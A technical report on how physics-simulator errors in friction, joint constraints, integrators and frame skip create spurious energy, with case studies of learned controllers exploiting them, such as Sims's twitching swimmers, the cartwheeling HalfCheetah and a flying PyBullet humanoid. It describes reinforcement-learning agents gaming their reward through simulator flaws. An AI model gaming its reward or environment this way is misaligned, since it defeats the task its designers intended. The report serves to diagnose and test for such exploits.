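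A foot can also ratchet forward. It presses down while pushing back, then takes most of its weight off the floor while sliding forward, and repeats this many times a second. The foot grips more during the push than during the slide, so the robot advances without taking a step.

Moving by vibration isn't necessarily an exploit, because small vibrating robots do it in reality. The simulator introduces an error when the vibration period is close to the timestep. Suppose an engine sets each step's friction limit from the load on the previous step, and a foot carries 600 N on even steps and nothing on odd ones. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the foot has up to 480 N of grip on odd steps, when it carries no load, and none on even steps, when it presses down with 600 N. On a real floor, the same motion would move the robot in the opposite direction or not at all.

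With a 2 ms step, this cycle repeats 250 times a second, which is too fast for most real motors to follow, but a simulated motor could follow it if nothing limits how quickly its force can change. Halving the timestep while keeping the motor commands the same shows whether the ratchet is real or numerical, because only a real one would keep roughly the same speed.

In the closest documented case, the soft robots shook themselves across the floor, but their energy came from how the simulator corrected overlaps, not from an error in the friction law.

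### Gripping with forces that cancel

The internal forces in the cube didn't affect its motion, and Le Lidec and colleagues say that such forces can seem innocuous for that reason. They matter when a controller's observations or reward depend on them, as with simulated force sensors in its fingertips or a penalty for pressing too hard. Those signals then depend partly on the solver, since two solvers can report different forces for the same motion. A controller that learns to respond to one solver's pattern of forces will not get that pattern from a real fingertip.

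Normal forces that cancel each other could have a larger effect, because they raise the friction limit. Suppose a gripper closes until its jaws reach a mechanical stop, exactly one block's width apart, with a 1 kg block between them. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the jaws hold the block if each presses with at least 6.1 N. Neither the jaws nor the block can move sideways, so the jaws' forces on the block cancel whatever their size. The contact laws therefore allow both zero force, which lets the block fall, and 10 N from each jaw, which holds it. Rigid-body mechanics doesn't determine which is right, so the solver's starting guess and order of updates may decide whether the gripper holds the block.

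This works only when something rigid backs both sides of the object. If a motor holds a jaw that is free to move, the equation of motion ties the grip force to the motor's torque, which the controller has to supply. MuJoCo's soft contact model also removes the ambiguity, because it gives every contact problem a single solution. Le Lidec and colleagues note that cancelling forces can occur in the normal direction, but they measured sideways forces under a cube, not a grip. The most direct test of a suspicious grasp is to compare the motor torque at the jaws with the torque needed to produce the reported grip force.

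## Joint limits, joint drift and constraint forces

Whether the engine uses maximal or reduced coordinates, the solver that handles contact and friction also has to keep joints within their limits, for example by stopping a knee from bending backwards. In maximal coordinates, it also computes a force at every hinge to hold the links together. When these forces are wrong, links separate or joints bend too far, and the engine then corrects the error with forces that a real hinge would not supply.

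### How a joint comes apart

Suppose a joint holds a 1 kg weight 50 cm from a fixed pivot while the weight circles at 5 m/s. At the start of a 2 ms step, the weight is moving exactly at right angles to the line from the pivot. The engine then moves it 1 cm in a straight line. Its new distance from the pivot is √(0.5² + 0.01²) = 0.5001 m, so the joint has stretched by 0.1 mm. The stretch comes from moving the weight along a tangent instead of a curve, not from a solver error. Without a correction, it grows to about 4 cm in the first second.

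For an arm of length *L* moving at speed *v* with time step *h*, the stretch per step is about *v*²*h*²/(2*L*), so doubling the speed quadruples it. ODE's manual describes a related problem in which a fast car's wheels tilt off their joints when it turns a corner, as though the axles had bent. This happens because the numerical errors grow with the wheels' rotation speed.

In generalized coordinates, the engine stores only the weight's angle. It adds 0.02 radians per step and calculates the position from the new angle, so the distance is always 50 cm. The angle may be wrong, but the joint can't open. *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, by Erez, Tassa and Todorov, gives this as one reason to prefer joint angles in robotics. They developed MuJoCo, which uses joint angles, but this advantage follows from geometry. They trace the habit of using maximal coordinates back to MathEngine,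 the engine that Taylor and Massey used.

A stretched joint can help a controller even if it adds no energy. If the controller is rewarded for reaching upwards, five joints that each open by 5 mm under load add 2.5 cm of reach.

### Baumgarte stabilization

Let *r* be the violation of a constraint, such as the 0.1 mm stretch. Its rate of change is *Jv*, and its second derivative is *J* *dv/dt* + (*dJ/dt*)*v*. An engine could simply require the second derivative to be zero. But then

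r(t) = r₀ + ṙ₀t

so an existing stretch never closes, and the slightest separation speed keeps widening it. In 1972, Joachim Baumgarte proposed requiring this instead:

r̈ = −2αṙ − α²r

This is the equation of a critically damped spring. A violation that starts at zero velocity shrinks as (1 + *αt*)e^(−*αt*). With *α* = 50 per second, a 1 mm violation falls to 0.04 mm in a tenth of a second.

MuJoCo's target acceleration has the same form, but it sets the goal of an optimization problem instead of adding the force directly. The term (*dJ/dt*)*v* accounts for the curvature that the tangent leaves out. For the circling weight, it is 50 m/s², about five times gravity. MuJoCo computes this term for constraints that connect or weld two bodies but omits it for contacts, where the derivative is too complicated. According to the documentation, this omission introduces an error that depends on velocity.

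Engines that solve for velocities use a shorter version. The violation after a step is roughly

r⁺ = r + h Jv⁺

To remove a fraction *β* of it, the engine needs *r*⁺ = (1 − *β*)*r*, which gives

Jv⁺ = −βr/h

This is the correction that ODE also applies to overlapping bodies, and Bullet's source code, as mirrored on Rust Digger, defines the fraction in the same words as ODE's manual. If *v*\* is the velocity without any constraint force, the impulse is

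λ = −(J M⁻¹ Jᵀ)⁻¹ (Jv* + βr/h)

The *Jv*\* term stops the links from separating, as a real hinge would, while the *βr/h* term, which has no equivalent in a real hinge, pulls them back together.

With *β* = 0.2, each step adds 0.1 mm of stretch for the circling weight and removes a fifth of the existing stretch, so the stretch settles at 0.5 mm. Even with *β* = 1 it would be 0.1 mm, because the weight still moves in a straight line during each step. ODE's manual also says that a setting of 1 won't usually remove the whole error, and warns that it can make some systems unstable.

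### Limits and closed loops

Storing a pose as joint angles keeps hinges together but doesn't enforce joint limits. An engine can store an angle of 95 degrees for a knee that should stop at 90, so it has to detect the violation and push back, much as it does when a foot sinks into a floor. MuJoCo treats a joint limit as a frictionless contact. The limit is soft, so a loaded joint rests slightly beyond it. With MuJoCo's default settings and an impedance of 0.95, a motor applying 10 N·m to a shin with a moment of inertia of 0.05 kg·m² holds the knee about 0.2 degrees past its limit.

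A closed loop, such as two hands gripping a bar, also depends on a constraint that can drift. Every joint angle can be within its limits while the hands are a centimetre farther apart than their grip points on the bar.

MuJoCo's weld constraint, which fixes one body to another, measures a twist of angle *θ* as sin(*θ*/2). This value hardly changes with the angle near 180 degrees, and the documentation warns that the constraint becomes weak there. A controller strong enough to twist a welded tool most of the way to 180 degrees could therefore twist it the rest of the way more easily.

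A controller can rest a robot's weight on its joint limits without exploiting a simulator error. The ant-like robot that comes with PyBullet, Bullet's Python interface, can stand with its motors off because its joint limits carry the load, and a real robot with solid stops could do the same. The behavior becomes an exploit when the simulated limit gives way or pushes back too hard.

### Getting speed back from a limit

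Like a floor, a joint limit can only push, so it can't take back any excess speed that its correction creates.

The same shin, with a moment of inertia *I* of 0.05 kg·m², can gain energy in an engine with *β* = 0.2 and a step *h* of 2 ms. The motor applies a torque *τ* of 10 N·m and presses the knee *θ* = 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) past its limit, which takes *τθ* = 1 J of work. When the motor switches off, the correction swings the shin back at *βθ/h* = 10 rad/s, which gives it ½ × 0.05 × 10² = 2.5 J of kinetic energy. The controller gains 1.5 J each time it repeats this cycle.

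The energy returned exceeds the motor's work when ½*I*(*βθ/h*)² is greater than *τθ*, or

θ > 2τh² / (Iβ²)

For this knee, the threshold is 2.3 degrees. With *β* = 0.8, it drops to 0.14 degrees, and the 5.7-degree violation returns 40 J. Larger timesteps raise the threshold for a given angle but also make larger violations more likely.

Reaching the threshold is the main difficulty for a controller. A solver that converges accounts for the motor's torque when it computes the limit force, so a steady push doesn't drive the knee deeper. A knee that swings into its limit gets back less energy than it loses, as a foot does in an ordinary landing. For the controller to gain energy, the solver must fail to converge while the leg is loaded and converge again once the load is gone. The controller might create both conditions by pressing a light foot hard against the floor and then lifting it.

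ODE's manual documents another error at joint limits. When a motor starts to move a joint away from its stop, the engine may apply too much force for one step, which makes the joint jump. A setting called the fudge factor scales down the excess force, but the default value of 1 doesn't reduce it, and too small a value can prevent the motor from moving the joint off its stop. A controller could gain a little extra energy each time it pushed off from a stop. ODE's softness setting for stops isn't a reliable remedy, because the manual says it doesn't work as expected on powered joints.

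A joint limit in MuJoCo behaves as a damped spring, so it should return less energy than it receives unless the spring is too stiff for the timestep. In September 2026, MuJoCo's developers added an integrator that by default replaces an overly stiff spring with the stiffest one that won't rebound at the chosen timestep.

### Light parts between heavy ones

ODE's manual says that joints between large and small masses have a harder time keeping their error low, and gives a whip as an example. The reason is the same as for the stack of blocks at the start of this report. Suppose a body of mass *M* hangs from a light link of mass *m*, which hangs from the ceiling. Each sweep of projected Gauss-Seidel leaves a fraction

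M / (M + m)

of the error in the joint forces. If a 1 kg body hangs from a 10 g link, 99% of the error survives each sweep and 82% survives twenty. ODE's iterative solver makes twenty by default, although it converges somewhat faster than the plain method. The joints then hold too little of the weight, so they stretch until the growing correction makes up the difference.

Starting from the previous step's forces helps, but some engines don't do this for joints. According to Rapier's *integration parameters*, it is off by default for joints in maximal coordinates, though it noticeably improves the convergence of stiff assemblies. ODE's manual suggests increasing CFM, the constraint softness described earlier, which makes the equations easier to solve but the joints spongier. It also says more iterations won't help much when constraints nearly duplicate one another, as they may for a robot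 standing on several legs.

Using joint angles reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the limits and contacts still need a solver. In *Simulation disrespecting joint limits*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, mccunnj describes a 24-joint robot in Isaac Sim, which runs on PhysX. Pressing the robot's foot against the ground pushed its ankle past the limit. Someone replied that the solver might be running out of iterations. mccunnj kept doubling the iteration count, but the ankle stayed in range only at the maximum of 255, with much higher joint stiffness and damping.

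Raising the ankle masses from 0.001 to 0.1 let mccunnj reduce the iterations to 128, but at 32 the ankle still bent too far. A mass-ratio problem would produce this pattern, although nobody in the thread confirmed the cause. mccunnj wanted to train the robot to walk and had already restricted the controller to target angles within the joint limits. Minor violations still occurred in training, because a load can push a joint past its limit even when the target angle is within it. Nobody reported whether the controller benefited from these violations.

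Adjusting the solver doesn't always help. In *Prevent robot going through obstacle showing unstable behaviour*, a question on the Gazebo simulator's forum, a team was training a robot in ODE to avoid an obstacle. When the robot hit the obstacle, the two stayed overlapped and the robot's joints drifted apart. Changing the iterations, the error correction and the damping made no difference. In another question about Gazebo, christophfroehlich (2022) traced joint problems that looked like a solver error to wrong inertia tensors, which describe how each link resists rotation. Correcting the tensors fixed the joints without any change to the solver.

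MuJoCo can create a similar problem even when the model is correct. To save computation, it uses the robot's initial pose to estimate how easily each constraint can move its bodies. In severe cases the estimate is near zero, which makes the constraint almost infinitely hard and causes the simulation to diverge. An optional setting, diagexact, computes the exact value at every step.

### What momentum rules out

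Let *m* be a robot's total mass and *V* the velocity of its centre of mass. Then

m dV/dt = mg + F_floor + F_other

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *F_other* covers any other outside force, such as a push that the designers added. Motors, hinges and joint limits don't appear, because their forces are internal.

In maximal coordinates, the engine applies each joint impulse to one link and its exact opposite to the other, so the impulses cancel even when an unconverged solver gets their size wrong. ODE's manual warns that redundant constraints, such as two ball joints used to make one hinge, can send a body flying "with complete disregard for gravity". One link can fly off like this while the others recoil, but the centre of mass of the whole assembly can't unless one of the constraints attaches the assembly to the world.

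Energy gained inside a joint can make the robot jump higher if it is released while the robot is on the ground. If the shin that gained 1.5 J kicks in mid-air, the rest of the robot recoils and the centre of mass stays on its parabola. On the ground, the same kick increases the upward force from the floor. For a 10 kg robot, 1.5 J could add at most 1.5 cm of height, while the 39 J surplus at *β* = 0.8 could add 40 cm. But once the robot leaves the floor, it loses 9.81 m/s of upward velocity every second. To stay up for three seconds and land at the same height, it would have to take off at 14.7 m/s and rise 11 m.

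A robot that hovers is either violating conservation of momentum or being pushed up by something outside it. An energy check may not detect this, because a hovering robot doesn't gain height or speed.

| What the robot does | Energy | Momentum | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbs speed up in the air without motor work, centre of mass stays on its parabola | Surplus | Balances | Joint limits, joint correction |
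| Jumps too high, then follows a parabola | Surplus | Balances | Joint limits, floor correction |
| Stops falling with no outside force recorded | May balance | Doesn't balance | Integrator, speed caps |
| Stops falling while the engine reports a force from something it isn't touching | May balance | Balances if the false force is included | Collision detection |

Speed caps are easy to overlook. Suppose a 10 kg robot throws a 1 kg arm downwards at 30 m/s and the engine limits every body to 20 m/s. The cap removes 10 N·s of downward momentum, so the centre of mass gains 1 m/s upwards. Gravity cancels that in a tenth of a second, so a robot that could repeat the throw ten times a second would stay in the air.

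The integrator can also violate conservation of momentum, and here joint angles are a worse choice than maximal coordinates. Erez and colleagues removed the floor and gravity from a simulated humanoid, so its momentum should have stayed constant. Engines that use maximal coordinates conserved linear momentum better than MuJoCo, which uses joint angles. Erez and colleagues explain that in maximal coordinates, constant momentum is a linear condition on the velocities, which an integrator can follow without accumulating errors, while in joint angles the condition is nonlinear.

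For a limb of mass *m_l* whose centre is a distance *L* from the joint, turning steadily at *ω*, the momentum error in one semi-implicit Euler step is about

½ m_l L ω (ωh)²

With a 1 kg limb, *L* = 0.3 m, *ω* = 30 rad/s and 240 steps per second, the error is 0.07 N·s per step, compared with the 0.41 N·s that gravity gives a 10 kg robot. At 60 rad/s the error is eight times as large and exceeds the impulse from gravity. Over a full turn at constant speed, the errors point in every direction and cancel, but they may not cancel if the limb swings faster one way than the other. In principle, a simulated robot could therefore fly by flapping its limbs.

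### The humanoid that learned to fly

tingxfan, in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, reports training PyBullet's humanoid with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and a curiosity reward. To tingxfan's surprise, the humanoid learned to fly. Curiosity rewards are typically higher in situations that the controller's own model predicts badly. The model predicts a physics error badly at first, so the controller may learn to trigger the error even when flying has no other use.

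Two other users replied with similar problems. One had a robot that shot into the air whenever it started to fall over, but did not mention learning. The other was training a four-legged robot to jump and wrote that it seemed to have found a way to use its motors to overcome gravity.

Erwin Coumans, Bullet's author, answered that the humanoid can have issues "if you are not careful". He named joint limits, excessive forces or torques, and a large timestep as possible causes, and recommended smaller torques and a smaller timestep. The thread is anecdotal, with no measurements of momentum or contact forces, and nobody in it isolated a cause or said whether the advice worked.

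Conservation of momentum helps distinguish the suggested causes. A joint limit that returns too much energy could explain a huge leap but not sustained flight, because its forces are internal and can't change the humanoid's total momentum. Large torques alone couldn't explain sustained flight either. Large torques combined with a large timestep could, because fast limbs produce large momentum errors if the humanoid is simulated using joint angles, as it is by default in Bullet. A false contact with the floor is also possible. Coumans's advice would reduce most of these errors at once, so even if it had worked, it wouldn't have identified the cause.

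A better test would start from a saved mid-air state and replay the same motor commands with the floor removed. If the humanoid still stays up, the floor isn't holding it. Halving the timestep, with the same torques over the same simulated time, should roughly halve any lift from the integrator. Lift from a speed cap should disappear when the cap is removed.

Unity's *ArticulationBody setup flies around in play mode with no forces applied*, a bug report from the game engine's issue tracker, describes a jointed body that flew without any controller. The body fell to the ground, convulsed and flew off into the distance, but only if its set of joints was complex enough and a separate cube was falling somewhere in the scene. The cube didn't have to touch the body, so the error must be in the software. The report specifies the conditions much more precisely than the PyBullet thread does, but it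 doesn't identify the fault, and Unity marked it "Won't Fix".

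## Timestep, integrator and gains of energy

Coumans advised the owner of the flying humanoid to use a smaller timestep. This can help because a simulator can create energy even when every contact and joint force is correct. The integrator, which turns accelerations into new velocities and positions, treats each force as constant for a whole step, although real forces change continuously. The simulated system can gain or lose energy depending on which moment's forces the integrator uses.

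### A spring under three rules

A weight on an undamped spring is a good test because its energy should never change. Many parts of a simulated robot behave like this weight, including soft contacts, joint limits and motors that hold a joint at a target angle. If the spring has stiffness *k* and the weight has mass *m*, the natural frequency is *ω* = √(*k*/*m*) radians per second. At displacement *x* and velocity *v*, the weight's acceleration is −*ω*²*x* and its energy per kilogram is *E* = ½(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²).

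Explicit Euler, the simplest rule, uses the old position and the old velocity throughout:

v⁺ = v − hω²x, x⁺ = x + hv

When these go into the formula for energy, the terms containing *xv* cancel, which leaves

E⁺ = (1 + (ωh)²) E

Every step therefore adds energy, wherever the weight is. With *ω* = 100 rad/s (about 16 oscillations a second) and a 2 ms step, each step multiplies the energy by 1.04. The weight has about 7 times its original energy after 50 steps, or 0.1 s, and over 300 million times after a full second. A 1 ms step reduces the growth in 0.1 s to a factor of 2.7, but the energy still grows however short the step is.

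Semi-implicit Euler makes one change. It moves the weight with the new velocity:

v⁺ = v − hω²x, x⁺ = x + hv⁺

This rule exactly conserves a quantity that differs slightly from the energy:

v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

The last term is at most *ωh*/2 times the sum of the first two in magnitude, so the true energy stays near a fixed value when *ωh* is below 2, within about 11% in the example. Above 2, the weight overshoots further on every step and the energy grows without limit. MuJoCo doesn't offer explicit Euler, and its manual describes semi-implicit Euler as strictly better.

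Implicit Euler uses the force at the end of the step:

v⁺ = v − hω²x⁺, x⁺ = x + hv⁺

Implicit Euler is explicit Euler run backwards in time, so each step divides the energy by 1 + (*ωh*)². It is stable at any timestep, but the example weight keeps only 14% of its energy after 0.1 s. Solving the two update equations together gives the new velocity from the current state, *v*⁺ = (*v* − *hω*²*x*)/(1 + (*ωh*)²). For a weight starting at rest, semi-implicit Euler would give the same velocity if the mass were *m* + *h*²*k*.

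The table adds fourth-order Runge-Kutta (RK4), which evaluates the forces at four trial states in each step and combines the results.

| Rule | Energy after 0.1 s, starting from 1 | Stable when |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 7.1 | Never |
| Semi-implicit Euler | About 1, with a wobble | ωh is below 2 |
| Implicit Euler | 0.14 | Always |
| RK4 | 0.99996 | ωh is below about 2.8 |

A stable integration rule can still add energy if something interrupts the oscillation. The foot in the section on penetration that left the floor with four times its landing energy had an *ωh* of 1.7. If the spring had been permanent, the foot would have lost the extra energy later in the cycle, but the contact ended first.

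### Why stiff joints need short steps

Many learned controllers output target angles instead of torques. A servo, which in simulation is a simple formula, then applies a torque proportional to the distance from the target, so the joint behaves like a spring. With a stiffness of 1,000 N·m/rad and a moment of inertia of 0.01 kg·m², its natural frequency is √(1000/0.01) = 316 rad/s. Semi-implicit Euler is stable only if

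h < 2/316 s = 6.3 ms

At 7 ms, the angle error changes sign and grows by a factor of 2.5 on every step. An error of 0.1 degrees becomes about 10 degrees after five steps, or 35 ms. The motor usually has a torque limit, so the joint shakes at full torque instead of the error growing without bound.

The limit also depends on what the robot is doing. The inertia of 0.01 kg·m² applies when only one side of the joint can move. If the links on both sides have that inertia and both are free to turn, the joint's effective inertia halves and the limit falls to 4.5 ms. With a 5 ms step, the same joint could be stable while the ground holds one link still and unstable in mid-air. A controller could learn to lift the leg whenever the instability helped. The stiffest spring acting on the lightest part sets the limit for the whole robot, so a single small toe can make an otherwise safe timestep too long.

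Adding damping can make matters worse. If the engine calculates a damping torque from the velocity at the start of the step, that torque on its own multiplies the velocity by 1 − *hb*/*I*, where *b* is the damping coefficient and *I* the moment of inertia. When *hb*/*I* exceeds 1, the damper reverses the motion, and when it exceeds 2, the joint moves faster after each step. For a spring and damper together, the limit is

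(ωh)² + 2hb/I < 4

Critical damping requires *b* = 6.3 N·m·s/rad here. If the engine computes the damping torque from the velocity at the start of the step, this damping lowers the timestep limit from 6.3 ms to 2.6 ms. If the engine uses the velocity at the end of the step, the damper divides the velocity by 1 + *hb*/*I* and can never reverse it, and the limit rises to about 15 ms.

Taylor and Massey's evolved creatures had servos of this kind and were simulated with a timestep of 50 ms. If MathEngine calculated the servo torques at the start of each step, any undamped joint with a natural frequency above 40 rad/s, about six oscillations a second, would have been unstable. This may be why some creatures exploded even though the researchers limited the joint forces. They stopped evaluating any creature that caused too many engine warnings or reached very high velocities. A creature that gained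 energy more slowly could have passed both checks.

### Energy from spinning

A spinning body can gain energy with no spring at all. A phone thrown into the air tumbles because its mass isn't distributed equally around its three axes. If *Ω* is its spin and *I* is now its inertia matrix, then in a frame that turns with the phone

I dΩ/dt = −Ω × IΩ

The right-hand side is the gyroscopic torque. It is always perpendicular to the spin, so it does no work and only redirects the rotation. But if the engine holds this torque constant for a step, the spin moves in a straight line where it should curve, and the kinetic energy rises by

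½h² gᵀI⁻¹g, with g = Ω × IΩ

This change in energy is never negative. For a body whose moments of inertia are in the ratio 1:2:3, turning at 50 rad/s with equal spin about each of its three axes, a 2 ms step adds about 0.19% to the energy. At that rate the energy would more than double in a second, and the growth speeds up because the percentage gain rises with the square of the spin. A controller rewarded for throwing or spinning an object could benefit from the added energy.

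A simulator can also add energy to linked limbs by holding their Coriolis and centrifugal terms constant for a step. The error grows as the limbs rotate faster.

MuJoCo's *Changelog* lists three changes in 2026 to how the simulator handles loose spinning bodies. In April, the developers introduced the midpoint rule, which uses the average of the spins at the start and end of each step. It conserves kinetic energy almost perfectly when no outside torque acts. But the rule treated outside forces as constant during the step, so bodies could gain energy from contacts and fluids. In May, the developers switched the rule off in fluids and restricted it to one integrator. In July, they replaced it with an estimate of how the gyroscopic torque changes during the step, which also works with contacts and fluids. Spinning bodies no longer gain energy, though tumbling ones now lose a little.

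The April repair had therefore replaced one source of energy with another. These changes also make the engine's version an experimental variable, because objects could spin differently in July than they did when a controller was trained in April, even with the same robot model and timestep.

### What MuJoCo's integrators do

MuJoCo has five integrators. Four of them take a single step using the new velocity to update positions, and they differ mainly in which forces they evaluate at the end of the step. They estimate those forces from derivatives, which changes the inertia matrix *M* to an effective one:

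M̂ = M + hD + h²K

The matrix *D* describes how forces fall as velocity rises, and *K* how they fall as position changes. For the weight on a spring, *K* is the stiffness *k*, and the formula gives the same *m* + *h*²*k* as before.

| Integrator | Forces it treats implicitly | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Joint damping | Instability from strong joint damping | Motor damping and gyroscopic forces can still add energy |
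| implicitfast | Most velocity-dependent forces, but not Coriolis forces in linked bodies | Instability from motor damping and fluid drag, energy gain in loose spinning bodies | About the same computation as Euler, but linked pendulums can still diverge |
| implicit | The same, plus Coriolis forces in linked bodies | Instability in fast multi-link pendulums | More computation, and pendulums lose energy |
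| RK4 | None | Most energy error in undamped systems | Four force evaluations per step, and less stability under strong damping |
| discrete | Damping, springs, servos, contacts and joint limits, but not Coriolis forces in linked bodies | Instability from stiff springs and servos | Extra damping, and some features don't work with it yet |

None of the first three treats contact forces implicitly. The developers say their tests found little benefit in doing so. These three also treat the position part of a servo explicitly, so stiff servos still limit the timestep.

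For the example servo with critical damping, the longest stable step depends considerably on the integrator. With Euler, the limit is 2.6 ms if the damping is in the motor and 15 ms if the user assigns the same damping to the joint, because Euler treats only joint damping implicitly. With implicitfast, the limit is 15 ms in both cases. RK4 is stable up to 8.8 ms but needs four force evaluations per step, so each evaluation covers only 2.2 ms. The discrete integrator has no limit, at least with MuJoCo's default solver.

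MuJoCo's developers recommend implicitfast for most models and RK4 for systems that nearly conserve energy. In their RK4 example, a complicated pendulum diverges quickly under Euler and implicitfast, loses energy under implicit and conserves it well under RK4. They report that RK4 performs better on energy-conserving systems even when the single-step methods use a timestep four times shorter, which makes the computation equal. In their example for gyroscopic forces, an ellipsoid rolling down a slope diverges quickly under Euler, but implicit and implicitfast both handle it well.

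The discrete integrator, introduced in September 2026, solves for the contact forces and the new velocity together. In the older integrators, the solver finds contact forces using the ordinary inertia *M*, and the integrator may then update the velocity with a different inertia. The discrete integrator uses *M̂* for both, so a stiff servo and a stiff contact no longer work against each other. The manual still describes the integrator as under active development and subject to change.

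The stability of `discrete` depends on the solver. With projected Gauss-Seidel, `discrete` leaves out the terms for motors and tendons, so a position servo again has a timestep limit. The acceleration MuJoCo reports is also now the change in velocity divided by the timestep *h*, so the same state gives different accelerations at different timesteps. A controller that uses a simulated accelerometer will observe this difference.

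The extra damping can be large for a stiff joint. At a 2 ms step, the undamped example servo has (*ωh*)² = 0.4, so implicit treatment removes 29% of its energy on every step and about 97% in one oscillation. A robot that would shake on undamped servos in reality can therefore stand steadily in the simulator, and a controller may learn to rely on that stability. Because the controller gains no energy from the damping, a check that looks only for surplus energy would miss this. Setting the simulated motor's damping to match the real motor's, and then checking that a shorter step doesn't change the motion, would help reveal it.

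### How often the controller acts

The simulator usually holds each of the controller's commands for several physics steps. The number of steps per command is called the frame skip. With a 2 ms timestep and a frame skip of 5, the controller chooses a new command every 10 ms.

Frame skip matters most when the controller computes torques. Suppose it imitates the earlier spring with *ω* = 100 rad/s by measuring the weight's position and commanding the force the spring would exert there. If the simulator holds that force for five steps of 2 ms, the weight moves but the force is still the one calculated for its old position. The energy grows by an average factor of about 1.4 per command, or about 29 in 0.1 s, although the same semi-implicit rule was stable when the spring force was updated at every step.

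This energy growth comes from the motor, not from integrator error. With perfect integration, the energy would grow even faster, by a factor of about 58. A real robot with a slow control loop would also shake. Researchers can avoid the problem by having the controller set target angles while a servo updates its torque at every physics step.

A larger frame skip also limits how often a controller can change its command. A controller that can do so at every 2 ms step can reverse a motor 500 times a second and produce motions that the integrator handles badly. A frame skip of 5 lowers this to 100 times a second. This makes some exploits harder, although a held command can still drive a light limb to a speed that the timestep can't resolve.

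Integration error can also make a simulated motor overshoot its commanded force. MuJoCo can model a motor whose force approaches the command gradually, with a time constant *t*. On each step of length *h*, Euler integration changes the force by a fraction *h*/*t* of the difference between the current and commanded values. If the time constant is 1 ms and the timestep is 1.5 ms, a command to go from 0 to 10 N gives 15 N after one step. If *h* is greater than 2*t*, the force overshoots by more on every step. MuJoCo also offers an exact formula that doesn't overshoot at any timestep.

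Frame skip also complicates tests for exploitation. A test that halves the timestep has to double the frame skip too. Otherwise the controller acts twice as often, and a loss of reward might come from that instead of from the smaller integration error.

### The swimmers that twitched

The clearest reported case of a controller exploiting integration error is Sims's evolved creatures. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but could accumulate errors at higher speeds. Some creatures evolved for swimming twitched small body parts quickly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

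Small parts suit this trick because they have low inertia. Halving every dimension of a part cuts its moment of inertia to 1/32. With a joint-limit spring of the same stiffness, the fraction of energy that explicit Euler adds at each step is then 32 times as large. Sims also set a joint's maximum strength by the cross-section of the parts it connected, so a tiny part on a large body could have had a powerful motor. Frame skip didn't limit his creatures' control either, because their neural networks updated twice for every physics step.

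Water drag is another possible source of energy. Drag depends on a part's surface area and mass depends on its volume, so a thin part has a lot of drag for its mass. If the drag force was out of date by the end of the step, it could have reversed the part's motion and left the part moving faster than before, as an explicit damper can. Lehman and colleagues don't say which force the creatures exploited, or whether the Euler method was explicit or semi-implicit.

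The final version of Sims's simulator used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method that estimated its own error and shortened the step when necessary. This fix is consistent with the diagnosis, but the account includes no measurements of speed or energy from before and after the change.

### The cheetah that learned to cartwheel

The HalfCheetah case is better documented, although its cause is less clear. This standard MuJoCo test rewards a flat, two-legged figure for moving forward quickly. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used it in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* to study how much a learning algorithm improves when its settings, such as the learning rate, are tuned automatically.

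Their algorithm, PETS, trains a group of neural networks to predict the simulator's next state. It uses these networks to evaluate many sequences of actions, performs the beginning of the best one in MuJoCo, and then plans again. Each learner had 300 episodes of 1,000 actions. That total of 300,000 actions is very small by the standards of modern reinforcement learning, although the tuning process ran many learners.

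Some agents learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel and keep cartwheeling. With the best tuning method, the top five agents scored around 50,000, while many agents that ran normally scored about 10,000. The score is roughly the forward speed in metres per second, summed over 1,000 actions, so 50,000 means an average of about 50 m/s, or 180 km/h.

Some runs became so fast that MuJoCo stopped with a numerical overflow. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the warning, which reports an invalid or huge acceleration in the first coordinate after 40.42 simulated seconds. The paper describes the cartwheel as exploitative and says that the simulator couldn't keep up with the speed.

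The timestep makes this plausible. The standard HalfCheetah task uses 10 ms physics steps and a frame skip of 5. At 50 m/s, the figure travels half a metre per physics step. If it rolls like a wheel with a radius of half a metre, it also turns one radian, or 57 degrees. A foot can then complete most of its contact with the ground between two collision checks, and the momentum error described in the previous section is about half the limb's momentum on every step.

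However, neither account shows where the energy came from. HalfCheetah's motors have a torque limit, but they can apply full torque at any speed, so their power is unlimited. Friction would also allow the speed, since a robot with a friction coefficient of 0.4 could reach 50 m/s in about 13 seconds of a 50-second episode. The early cartwheels might therefore be valid physics for an unrealistic motor, and simulator errors might matter only later.

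Zhang and colleagues attribute the overflow to a bug that lets the forward speed rise to infinity. The overflow probably didn't earn reward, since it made the affected learners stop training. In HalfCheetah, a learned behaviour drove MuJoCo beyond the range where its results are meaningful, but it hasn't yet been shown to be an exploit in the sense used here. Comparing the motors' work with the gain in kinetic energy before the overflow would show whether the speed came from simulator error.

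Lambert later wrote in *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* (Interconnects) that the case had been added to DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples. Its inclusion doesn't establish the cause, because DeepMind uses the term broadly enough to include simulator bugs.

The tuning method affected whether learners found the cartwheel. One method returned a learner to an earlier checkpoint when its performance dropped. When the researchers used this method to tune the planner, it kept removing learners that stumbled or fell, so the learners developed a fast run but never the cartwheel. The method prevented the cartwheel by accident, and it could equally prevent a useful gait that learners reach only after a temporary drop in reward.

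### Robots that flew or jumped without learning

Similar behavior can appear without learning. In *Applying torque control makes object fly away from the secene*, m_kramar describes a short PyBullet script for Laikago, a four-legged robot. The script applied a constant torque of 62 N·m to one joint, with a timestep of 1/300 s, and the robot flew away. Either reducing the torque to 60 N·m or shortening the timestep to 1/400 s stopped this.

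Such a sharp threshold is typical of a stability limit, where small errors shrink on one side and grow on the other. The cause may be the script's angular damping, which m_kramar set to 100 for every link. If the engine calculates damping from the old velocity, the damping adds energy once its rate exceeds 2/*h*, which is 600 per second at the longer step and 800 at the shorter one. A constant rate of 100 per second is below both limits, so damping could explain the threshold only if its rate rises with speed. A slightly larger torque could then spin the joint fast enough to cross the limit. Running the script without damping would test this.

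Nobody in the thread diagnosed the fault. Another user reported the same problem but said that changing the timestep didn't help, so that user's robot may have had a different fault. As with the flying humanoid, the motor torque is internal to the robot, so the lift must have come from the floor or from an error in momentum.

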